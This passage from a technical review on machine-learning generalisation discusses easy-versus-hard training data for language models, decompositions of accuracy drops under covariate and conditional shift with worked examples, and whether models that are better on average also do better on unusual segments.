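| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Number of reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |

The ARC figures are fairly reliable, but those for StrategyQA and GSM8K are too imprecise to show whether easy examples recover most of the gap or less than half. The gap was also small on some datasets, so recovering almost all of it means gaining only a few points. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 86% to 92% on all of ARC, and from 48% to 57% on the MMLU questions.

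Hase and colleagues also found practical reasons to prefer easy data. Experts are expensive and make mistakes when labeling hard questions. If 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did. But here too, the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

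### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement comes partly from using different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each with no training. Suppose training on hard examples raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 52%, and training on easy ones raises it to 51.8%. The easy examples then recover 90% of the gain from hard ones, but both gains look small when compared with no training.

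The studies also rated difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human ratings, which Kordi and colleagues found to be only weakly related to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model-based difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on the competition problems. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving. It was in the hardest band, and three large models got it wrong. If human ratings don't reflect difficulty for a model, "easy" and "hard" training sets may be similarly difficult for it, so equal results would be unsurprising.

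That cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also rated questions by how badly smaller language models did on them, and easy data still recovered most of the gap. But those ratings separated only the easiest 30% of questions from the hardest 30%, while Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest 10% with the hardest 10%.

The model's existing knowledge probably matters more. Ten school-level examples can hardly teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model acquired in its original training. Examples in a prompt also cannot erase that knowledge, whereas Kordi and colleagues changed all of a model's parameters over five passes through a small dataset, which could erase some of it. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results on three of their four datasets when they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters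 on 160 examples.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems into seven levels by the length of the worked solution and fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 128,000 problems from one level. For a given amount of data, an intermediate level worked best. The best level was higher with more data and for models that were stronger before fine-tuning.

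To find out why, Liu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems whose difficulty depends on the number of operations. Training on easy problems improved results on easy test problems but worsened them on harder ones. Training on too few very hard problems worsened results at every level. They explain this as a trade-off in which hard problems are closer to the hard part of the test, but a model needs more of them to learn anything general.

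Five of the six datasets in the Kordi study have bands smaller than the smallest training set that Liu and colleagues used. Some of the harm from training on hard bands may therefore come from a shortage of examples, and larger bands might reduce it. Enlarging the easy bands would probably help less, because the gains from easy problems levelled off early in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Easy data seems to help less in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for success. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 hard problems, with or without 256 easy ones. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on those alone. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that act in simulated environments. Training on hard tasks generally produced larger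 gains than training on easy ones, by 8.7 points in one case, and training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards usually worked best. These results suggest that easy data can bring out a skill the model already has but is a poor way to build one it lacks.

### Mazes of controlled difficulty

Researchers can build difficulty into the task instead of relying on human or model ratings. Neuhaus, Flammarion and colleagues (2026) did this with mazes in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*. A model receives a square map and must list the moves that take a player to a treasure while avoiding holes. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 maps, ranging from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, and tested it on maps of up to 10×10.

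A larger map can still be easy if the treasure is close to the player, so the researchers also controlled the distance between the two, measured as the larger of the horizontal and vertical separations. In training, this distance never exceeded 5. They also varied the format of the map and of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The table gives average accuracy for three combinations of formats.

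| Map format | Written reasoning | Up to 6×6 | 7×7 to 10×10, any distance | 7×7 to 10×10, distance 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Description in words | Description in words | 86% | 58% | 2% |
| Grid of characters | Grid and description | 91% | 59% | 41% |

The bottom row shows the best result in the study, but even that model's accuracy fell from 65% on 7×7 maps to 20% on 10×10 maps when the treasure was far away. In the middle row, accuracy was 58% on large maps overall and 2% on those with a distant treasure. "Large maps" is therefore a poor description of the hard segment, because accuracy depends on how many of them have the player and treasure far apart. This is good evidence for looking at individual examples.

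A second experiment is less favourable to the view. The researchers placed every training maze inside a 10×10 map, so that size no longer varied, and tested each distance separately.

| Distance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, with description as reasoning | 89% | 80% | 68% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grid, with grid and description as reasoning | 86% | 84% | 74% | 61% | 50% | 33% | 21% | 10% |

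The grid model's accuracy declines steadily, as it should if longer routes are simply harder. The description model's accuracy drops from 41% to zero between distances 5 and 6, exactly where the training data ended. One extra square can't make a maze that much harder in itself, since the grid model lost only 11 points at the same step. Most of the description model's loss there must come from testing it on longer routes than it was trained on, as researchers who emphasise the distance between datasets would expect.

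Path length gave a similar result. With maps in grid format, models that wrote no reasoning, or only a description, almost always failed when the shortest route took more than nine moves. The training maps included routes of up to 14 moves, but very few longer than nine. The model that wrote out both the grid and a description still solved some maps that needed 13 moves.

### The circularity objection

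Critics can object that the approach is circular. If a hard example is defined as one that models get wrong, saying a segment is hard because it has many hard examples only repeats that models do badly on it.

The best reply is that difficulty scores predict results that were not used to calculate them. Şimşek and colleagues computed scores from ResNets, without labels, and used those scores to predict the accuracy of simpler kinds of network. Kordi and colleagues tested two newer Qwen models that were not used to produce the difficulty ratings, and both did worse on the harder bands. In the maze study, the researchers fixed the distances before giving any model the maps.

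This answers the charge of empty repetition, but it does not show that difficulty is a fixed property of an example. The image networks all learned from the same photographs, and language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so a gap in that shared material can look like a property of the example. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared difficulty ratings for the same questions in different languages. With a version of the theory that also estimates how sharply each question separates strong and weak models, the average rank correlation between languages was 0.48 on a set of mathematics problems and 0.47 on MMLU. Translation errors and imprecise estimates may account for some of the mismatch, but if difficulty were a fixed property of the question, the ratings should agree more closely. Şimşek and colleagues accept this and define their score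 as depending on the model and its training data as well as on the image.

A second objection is that these scores confuse rare examples with mislabelled ones, as the confidence scores did in the experiment by D'souza and colleagues. Confusion scores partly avoid this. Among the mistakes with very low scores, Şimşek and colleagues found many cars labelled "truck", which the networks had consistently agreed were cars from early in training. The highest scores went to unusual pictures, such as greyscale images and planes with no visible wings or tail. Confident agreement on a class other than the label is thus a useful warning that the label may be wrong. Somebody still has to check the pictures, because the low-score mistakes also included correctly labelled planes over the sea, which the networks classified as ships.

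Item response theory is more exposed because it relies on the answer key. If the key is wrong, correct answers are marked as failures, and the question moves towards the hardest band. A rating can be misleading even when the key is correct. One question in the hardest band asks how many people a pollster must survey for a margin of error of 2.5%. The calculation gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. Three large models missed the question, quite possibly because of the rounding. Anyone who plans to collect more training data for a segment's hardest examples should therefore read a sample of those examples first, since more data will not correct a faulty answer key.

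## The view that the causes of a drop must be separated

A bank may be able to predict from a dataset distance or a set of difficulty scores that its model will do worse in a new region, but it still has to decide what to do. Some researchers think the bank must first identify the cause of the drop in accuracy, because two drops of the same size can need different remedies.

Suppose a model that predicts loan defaults is 90% accurate in the region where the bank trained it and 80% accurate in each of two new regions. The northern region has a covariate shift. Many more of its applicants are self-employed, and although income and debts still predict default as they did in the training data, that data contained few self-employed people, so the model predicts their defaults less accurately. The southern region has a conditional shift. Its applicants look like those in the training data, but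 a large employer has closed, and people with the same income and debts now default more often.

In the north, the bank can give its existing self-employed borrowers more weight in training, or add records of self-employed people from anywhere. Neither step helps in the south, where more records from before the closure would only make the model fit the old relation more precisely. The bank needs recent outcomes from the south, or a new input, such as local unemployment, that captures what changed.

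One model can serve both the north and the home region, because the right prediction for a given applicant is the same in both. In the south the right prediction differs, so a model that can't tell the south from home may have to get worse in one to get better in the other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, argue that benchmarks have mostly tested the northern kind of problem, so conclusions drawn from them may not hold for the southern kind.

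### The three-term decomposition

Most real drops mix the two causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, devised a way to divide a drop between them. Write e_P(x) for the model's error rate on training-population cases with input x, and e_Q(x) for its error rate on target cases with the same input. The model gives the same answer to the same input in both places, so these rates can differ only if the labels do. With E_P and E_Q standing for averages over the training and target inputs, the generalisation gap is

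gap = E_Q[e_Q] − E_P[e_P]

The inputs and the relation both change between these two averages. To isolate the change in the relation, an analyst must compare e_P and e_Q over one fixed set of inputs that occur in both populations. If nobody in the training population is over 25, e_P is undefined for a 50-year-old. The model might make errors on 50-year-olds because its training data included none, or because the relation for older people is different in the new place, and an analyst cannot tell which from the two datasets.

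Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, S, in which the weight of each input is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are how common the input is in training and in the target. The weight is large where the input is common in both, and zero where either population lacks it. Adding and subtracting the two error rates averaged over S gives

gap = (E_S[e_P] − E_P[e_P]) + (E_S[e_Q] − E_S[e_P]) + (E_Q[e_Q] − E_S[e_Q])

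The intermediate averages cancel, so the three terms always add up to the gap.

- The change from training inputs to shared inputs is large when the target has more of the cases that the model already found hard at home. Reweighting the training data may be enough.
- The change of relation on shared inputs is large when the same inputs now lead to different labels. The developer needs labelled target cases or a missing input.
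- The change from shared inputs to target inputs is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The developer needs to collect and label cases of that kind.

Cai and colleagues cannot draw cases from S directly, so they estimate the averages by reweighting the data they have. They train a second model, a domain classifier, to predict from the input alone which population a case came from. With equal numbers from each population, they weight each training case by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from training. Cases typical of only one population therefore count for little. The original model's weighted error rates on the two sets of cases estimate the two middle averages.

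### A worked example

Suppose ordinary inputs make up 90% of the training population and 50% of the target population, and the rest are unusual. The model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs in both populations. It is wrong on 20% of unusual inputs under the training relation and 30% under the target relation.

Average error in training is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. In the target it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, so the gap is 11 percentage points.

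The simplest way to divide the gap is to change the mix first and the relation second. With the target's mix and the old relation, error would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%, so the mix accounts for 6 points and the relation for the other 5. If the relation changes first, error rises only to 7.5% because unusual inputs are still rare. The relation then accounts for 1 point and the mix for 10.

For the shared distribution, pq/(p+q) is 0.45/1.4, or 0.321, for ordinary inputs and 0.05/0.6, or 0.083, for unusual ones. Scaling these values to add up to one gives weights of 79.4% and 20.6%. Error on this shared mix is 8.1% under the old relation and 10.1% under the new one, so the three terms are about 1.6, 2.1 and 7.4 points, with some rounding.

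| Account | Points due to the mix | Points due to the relation | Relation's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first, relation second | 6 | 5 | 45% |
| Relation first, mix second | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Shared inputs | 8.9 (1.6 before the relation changes and 7.4 after) | 2.1 | 19% |

The accounts use the same error rates but differ because the relation changed only for unusual inputs, and each account uses a different population share for those inputs. The relation's contribution is the ten-point rise in error on unusual inputs multiplied by that share, which is 50% in the target, 10% in training and 20.6% in the shared mix. The last term of the shared account also includes some of the relation's effect, because it calculates the effect of the increase in unusual inputs using their new error rate of 30%. At the old rate, that increase would add 4.4 points of error instead of 7.4. Moving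 the difference to the relation's contribution raises it from 2.1 points to 5, as in the mix-first account.

Each split measures something different. Accuracy in the target population would be 5 points higher if the old relation still held there. Accuracy in the source population would be 1 point lower if the new relation applied there and the mix of inputs stayed the same. The new relation lowers accuracy by 2.1 points on inputs that are reasonably well represented in both populations.

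The mix-first figure looks the most useful, but it can be hard to estimate. It requires reweighting training cases by q/p, which gives each unusual case nine times the weight of an ordinary one. If unusual inputs were 0.1% of training instead of 10%, each would get a weight of 500, and a handful of records would determine the answer. In the shared account, no weight exceeds 1 before rescaling, which makes the estimate more stable, but the relation term ignores much of what happens on the least familiar inputs. Cai and colleagues call the division between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating them as similar in practice. Anyone who reports that a drop is "80% conditional" therefore needs to name the method used.

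### Tests on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues checked the decomposition on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what the diagnosis should be.

| What the researchers changed | Where the drop appeared | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out education, trained on West Virginia and tested on Maryland | Relation on shared inputs | Add education to the inputs | 61% to 70% |
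| Trained only on people aged 25 or under, tested on all ages | Shared to target inputs | Train on people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Over-represented people aged 25 or under, tested on all ages | Input terms, with more in the training-to-shared part than in the row above | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

Each diagnosis matched the known cause, and the remedy for that cause worked. A stronger test would also have tried the remedies meant for other causes, since adding a good input or more data often helps whatever the cause.

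Their satellite-image experiment comes closer to that. The task was to classify land use. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of world regions. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that pushes a network to build internal features that look the same for both populations. DANN reduced the loss from covariate shift, as intended, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew much larger, and DANN was no more accurate on the target than ordinary training. Features that make old and new images look alike can also discard differences that matter for the label. Someone who saw only the final accuracy would know that DANN had failed to help, but not that it had reduced one kind of loss while increasing the other.

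### Whether conditional shift dominates in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect drops in accuracy to have different causes in images and in tables. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the photograph contains nearly everything that determines its label, and the same picture gets the same label anywhere. A row in a table rarely contains everything that determines a person's income or health. If a factor missing from the table varies from place to place, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome varies too.

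They tested this with WhyShift, a benchmark built from five tabular datasets on income, house moves, public health insurance, road accidents and taxi journeys. It compares 22 training methods in more than 86,000 configurations. For the diagnosis, they applied the shared-input decomposition to the drop in accuracy of XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to the relation |
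|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income in California, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

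The researchers chose these seven to show a range of patterns, and constructed the last by sampling because the natural shifts included few strong covariate shifts. The wider analysis covers 169 pairs of training and target populations. Among pairs that lost more than eight points, the relation explained over half of the drop in 87.2% of cases according to the results section, or 80% according to the introduction. Both figures are large majorities, but they describe big drops, mostly between places, in economic and traffic data.

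The cause of the drop also affected how much the bank in the earlier example could learn from testing models on its training population. In the five settings where the relation explained most of the drop, a model's accuracy on the training population accounted for between 4% and 51% of the variation in its target accuracy. In the other two, it accounted for 75% and 84%.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended the analysis to 7,650 shifts. They took three of the census tasks and paired each of 51 US states and territories with the other 50, which gives 2,550 pairs per task. They conclude that the shifts are mainly conditional. However, their supporting charts show only the 500 pairs per task with the largest conditional component, and these would look conditional even if most of the other pairs did not. The shifts are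 also far from independent, since they reuse the same places and survey.

Their results on remedies are more persuasive. They wrote each table row out as text, used a language model to turn it into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. They then trained the network further on just 32 labelled cases from the target state. On the insurance task, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs. The gain was 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shift, where the diagnosis implied that target labels should help most. The method also used another 32 labelled target cases to choose its settings.

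Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a different conclusion using a broader collection of tasks. They ran 19 methods on TableShift's 15 yes-or-no tasks, which come from health, education, finance and public policy. They included only tasks on which a well-tuned model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The losses ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. No method eliminated the losses, and those designed for robustness narrowed them mainly by being less accurate on data like their training data.

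Models lost more accuracy when the frequencies of the labels changed more (label shift), with a correlation of about 0.7. Separate measures of covariate and conditional shift had no clear relation to the loss. In an exploratory analysis, Gardner and colleagues found that changes in the models' predictions correlated at 0.99 with covariate shift, and they suggest that covariate shift may explain most of the loss that label shift does not.

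This is weaker evidence against WhyShift than it appears, because a change in label frequencies usually also changes the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a cough occurs in 80% of people with flu and 20% of people without it. If flu rises from 10% to 40% of patients, the chance that a coughing patient has flu rises from 31% to 73%, even though flu causes the same symptoms. A decomposition by inputs would count this as a conditional shift. Label frequencies can also change because the inputs did, for instance when a clinic gets more elderly patients, so the correlation with label shift is consistent with either a conditional shift or a shift in inputs.

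The measures are also doubtful. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reuses them and gives their formulas. The measure of conditional shift compares a network's internal activations on the two sets of inputs and uses no target labels, so it would be zero for two clinics with identical X-rays but swapped labels. The measure of covariate shift was 43,566 on a sample of one TableShift task, but 12 and 42 on two others. A single value that far from the rest can bring a correlation close to 1 regardless of the results on the remaining tasks.

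Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether some models perform better under one kind of shift than under the other. They tested seven models on nine shifted datasets, six from WhyShift and three from TableShift. TabPFN v2, a newer version of the pretrained table model described earlier, had an average rank of 4.25, compared with 2.00 for CatBoost and 2.25 for XGBoost, two methods based on decision trees. It trailed XGBoost under both kinds of shift, but by less under covariate shift. The researchers conclude that it performs poorly when the relation changes. But its average rank on unshifted data from the same sources was 4.00, so most of its disadvantage was there before any shift. Several of the training sets also had more than the 10,000 rows it was built to handle.

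The evidence supports a narrower claim than "tables have conditional shift and images have covariate shift". Conditional shift seems to dominate when a model for US census outcomes moves between places and loses a lot of accuracy, but it was minor over seven years in New York. It also seems to have been small between demographic groups in five popular tabular benchmarks, where Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained for it. For images, they argue from how people make labels and do not measure the split. Cai and colleagues did measure it in the satellite study, and the input terms were the largest for the ordinary network. But they compared the network's features, not raw pixels, and the result reversed when DANN changed the features.

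### Tracing a drop to variables and subgroups

A hospital that knows a drop comes from the inputs still has dozens of inputs to check. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adds a breakdown by individual variable. The method first replaces the training population with the target one in three steps: basic traits such as age and sex, then the other inputs given those traits, then the outcome given all inputs. These steps are a version of the mix-first account. The method then divides the drop from the second and third steps among individual variables.

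For each set of variables, the method calculates how well a change in those variables alone would reproduce the pattern of drops across different kinds of patient. A variable's score, called its Shapley value, is the average improvement from adding it to every possible set of the others. A variable can change a lot between populations and still score near zero if the model barely uses it.

One model predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. It was 70% accurate on general patients and 53% accurate on patients with heart failure. The drop came mainly from differences in the inputs, which shows that a drop in tabular data need not come from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. A simple comparison of averages flagged nearly every variable as different, while the decomposition singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance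 use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

In the other case, the accuracy of a neural network that predicted public insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The changed relation was the main cause, as WhyShift also found for these two states. Annual income was by far the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain why, since the same income buys a different amount in each state.

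These scores show which variables help explain the pattern of drops, but they do not test whether any particular group of patients suffered a severe one. A model might be 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, a small change that could hide a large one among certain patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, address this with SHIFT, a series of statistical tests. For any subgroup A, they write the rise in error as

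rise in A = (E_Q[e_P | A] − E_P[e_P | A]) + E_Q[e_Q − e_P | A]

The first part is the effect of a changed mix within the subgroup, and the second is the effect of a changed relation. In the worked example, if all unusual inputs are treated as alike, error in that subgroup rises by 10 points, all from the relation. The 6 points that the mix contributed to the average disappear because they came from the subgroup's growth, not from a change inside it. Decomposing the average can therefore attribute most of the rise to the mix even when the only segment that got worse did so because of the relation.

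SHIFT works in two stages:

1. The analyst sets a minimum subgroup size and a maximum acceptable rise in error. For each cause, the test asks whether any subgroup of at least that size exceeds the limit. The procedure searches for the subgroups itself.
2. If one does, further tests ask whether a change in just a few variables could account for the rise in every subgroup, to within the same limit. Variables that pass become candidates for an expert to check.

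A yes-or-no test needs less data than an estimate of every variable's contribution, so the method suits smaller samples. But a candidate explanation passes the second stage when the test fails to reject it. With little data, tests reject few explanations, so wrong ones will often pass alongside the right one.

### Missing labels and missing variables

The main objection to this approach is that every one of these decompositions needs labelled cases from the target population, which people often lack. In the worked example, an analyst with only unlabelled target inputs could calculate the effect of the new mix and predict an error of 12.5%, but could not detect the other 5 points until the labels arrived. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe before using it cannot wait for those labels.

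Cai and colleagues consider a developer with enough target labels to test a model but too few to train a new one. This situation is common, and the decomposition, unlike the measured drop, gives the developer a reason to spend money on labels, on a new input or on neither.

A deeper difficulty is that a missing variable can make a covariate shift look like a conditional shift. Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, 80% of managers who speak fluent English earn over $50,000, and 40% of other managers do. If 90% of managers in California and 20% in Puerto Rico are fluent, the overall shares of high earners are 76% and 48%. This difference looks like a conditional shift if the data has no column for English fluency, but it is a covariate shift once that column is included.

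In WhyShift, Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for the people whose predicted incomes differed most between the California and Puerto Rico data. These were college-educated people in business, education and similar work. The researchers guessed that language mattered and added a census question on English proficiency, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same question did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, so the right variable to add depends on the target.

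The decomposition did not identify English as the cause. A large relation term can reflect a missing variable, a different definition of the outcome, measurement errors or a real change in how the world works, and each needs a different response. Someone who knows the place has to propose an explanation and test it.

Adding every available column is not safe either. The more columns there are, the easier it is for the domain classifier to tell the populations apart, and the fewer shared inputs remain. A column with the name of the state would separate the populations perfectly, leaving no shared inputs on which to compare the relations, as with the cat and dog photographs that differed in one pixel. With too few columns, however, a missing variable is mistaken for a changed relation. The split between causes therefore depends on the model and its inputs, which makes it a poor general description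 of how two populations differ, though a developer can at least change both.

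## Does a model that is better on average do better on unusual segments?

Separating the causes of a drop in accuracy requires labelled cases from the target population. A developer without them may prefer to build a model that is better on average and hope that it is also better on every segment. Results on whole test sets mostly support this hope, but results on parts of test sets often do not.

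### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern image networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new cases from its training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted test set. For most shifts, the points lay close to a single rising line, so models that were more accurate on the training distribution were generally more accurate on the shifted data too.

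The line is straight only on a suitable scale. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while one from 50% to 51% barely changes them, so the researchers used the probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then

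Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 1. A model with 84.1% accuracy in-distribution gets 69.1% on the shifted set, and one with 97.7% gets 93.3%. The better model is more accurate on both sets, and it loses about 4 points on the shifted set instead of 15.

Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of similar photographs. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. The satellite result is the most relevant to segments because Miller and colleagues scored each model on the world region where it did worst. Models also stayed on the same line when the researchers changed model size, trained for longer or added more of the same data.

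One explanation is that a weaker model rarely gets a case right when a stronger one gets it wrong. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, attribute this idea to Mania and Sra. The Rasch model similarly assumes that the stronger model has a better chance of answering each question correctly.

Some datasets were exceptions from the start. In Camelyon17, models have to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were about 95% accurate on the training hospitals were anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new hospital. The line also fitted poorly in most of the WhyShift tables where the relation between inputs and labels had changed.

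### Effective robustness

A training method that raises accuracy on a shifted test set may simply have made the model better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured how far a model lies above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy the line predicts

They illustrate the need for this with two imaginary models. The table adds predictions from the example line above.

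| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on the shifted set | The line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 63.4% | +11.6 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 78.3% | −2.3 points |

Model B is the better choice for either population, but Model A is more interesting to researchers, because whatever kept its loss of accuracy so small might also help a more accurate model.

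Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found few that were clearly more accurate on naturally different photographs than expected from their standard test accuracy. Methods that protect against artificial damage, such as noise and blur, often didn't help on these photographs. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections, but three of the best such models beat the expected accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, and another, trained on 300 million images, fell slightly below it.

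High effective robustness does not guarantee high accuracy on unusual data. Models trained on images altered to fool them averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames. But among models with one common design, those given this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the test than those without it.

These results made general improvement look sufficient, because ordinary progress moved models up the line and special methods seldom lifted them above it. Miller and colleagues concluded that "improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance as well", but left open whether this was the best way to improve out-of-distribution performance. According to Teney and colleagues, choosing models by in-distribution accuracy became a common recommendation.

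### Spurious correlations

A model can also become more accurate on average by learning a pattern that fails on an unusual segment. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes a system that has seen few cows on beaches and labels one an orca because of the background. Grass is spuriously correlated with cows here because it predicts "cow" in the training photographs but isn't part of a cow.

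Suppose one model relies on shape and recognises 90% of cows, wherever they are. Another also uses the background, and recognises 98% of cows on grass but only 40% of cows on beaches. Which model is more accurate overall depends on how many of the cows are on grass and how many are on beaches.

| Share of cows on grass | Shape model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data) | 90% | 95.1% |
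| 90% | 90% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% |
| 0% | 90% | 40% |

Anyone who compares the models on new cases from the training distribution will choose the background model. It also has higher average accuracy on any target population where more than about 86% of the cows are on grass, even though it is always 50 points less accurate on beach cows.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the condition, so a model that looks for tubes can miss untreated patients, who benefit most from a diagnosis.

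### Curved and reversed relations

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, looked for this pattern by measuring accuracy separately on a majority and a minority segment. They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. The majority segment made up most of the training data (90% in their standard example). Three of the datasets had a spurious correlation. In one of these, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. In the other three datasets, the minority segment was merely rare.

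The researchers plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy and found an upward-bending curve, which they call a "moon shape". The bend was pronounced in the datasets with a spurious correlation and slight in the others, and it grew when the researchers strengthened the correlation. In part of the range, models that were better on the majority were consistently worse on the minority. Average accuracy can still rise there, because the majority counts for most of it. But the curve eventually turns upwards, so on these datasets the models that did best on the majority also tended to do well on the minority. Methods that predict target accuracy from how often models agree overestimated it where there was a spurious correlation.

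Wrong labels can reverse the usual positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate out-of-distribution. The researchers then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The correlation became negative among networks that fitted all the corrupted labels, and weakened but stayed positive among the others.

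To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the task. This does little harm while those features vary as they did in training, but a shift in them can push many predictions the wrong way at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Suppose a model uses n irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift pushes against the correct answer by at least γ per unit of weight on average, and varies by σ. If C is the model's highest score for any case and the shift is large enough to outweigh the score of the case in question, then

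chance of error after the shift ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ, M and σ all equal to 1, γ at 0.5 and C at 10, the guaranteed minimum chance of error is 12% for 25 irrelevant features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100. More training data can increase the error, because the same rate of mislabelling produces more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The satellite experiment used far more label noise than a careful developer would accept, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not that it is common.

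Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding any noise. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions retrained for more passes were slightly more accurate on the training hospitals and less accurate at the new one. When they plotted only the ten-pass versions of all the networks together, differences between the networks hid this pattern. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals because they compared many finished models instead of different versions of one. They also found reversals in four of five other datasets.

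### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reversals inside test sets where accuracy on the line holds overall. Suppose three models are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate in-distribution, and get 5, 6 and 7 of ten new images right. Their ranking is the same on the new images, but it might reverse on four of them, where the models get 3, 2 and 1 right, while on the other six they get 2, 4 and 6. The researchers' method, OODSelect, tries to find those four images.

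It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and record each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each out-of-distribution example correctly.
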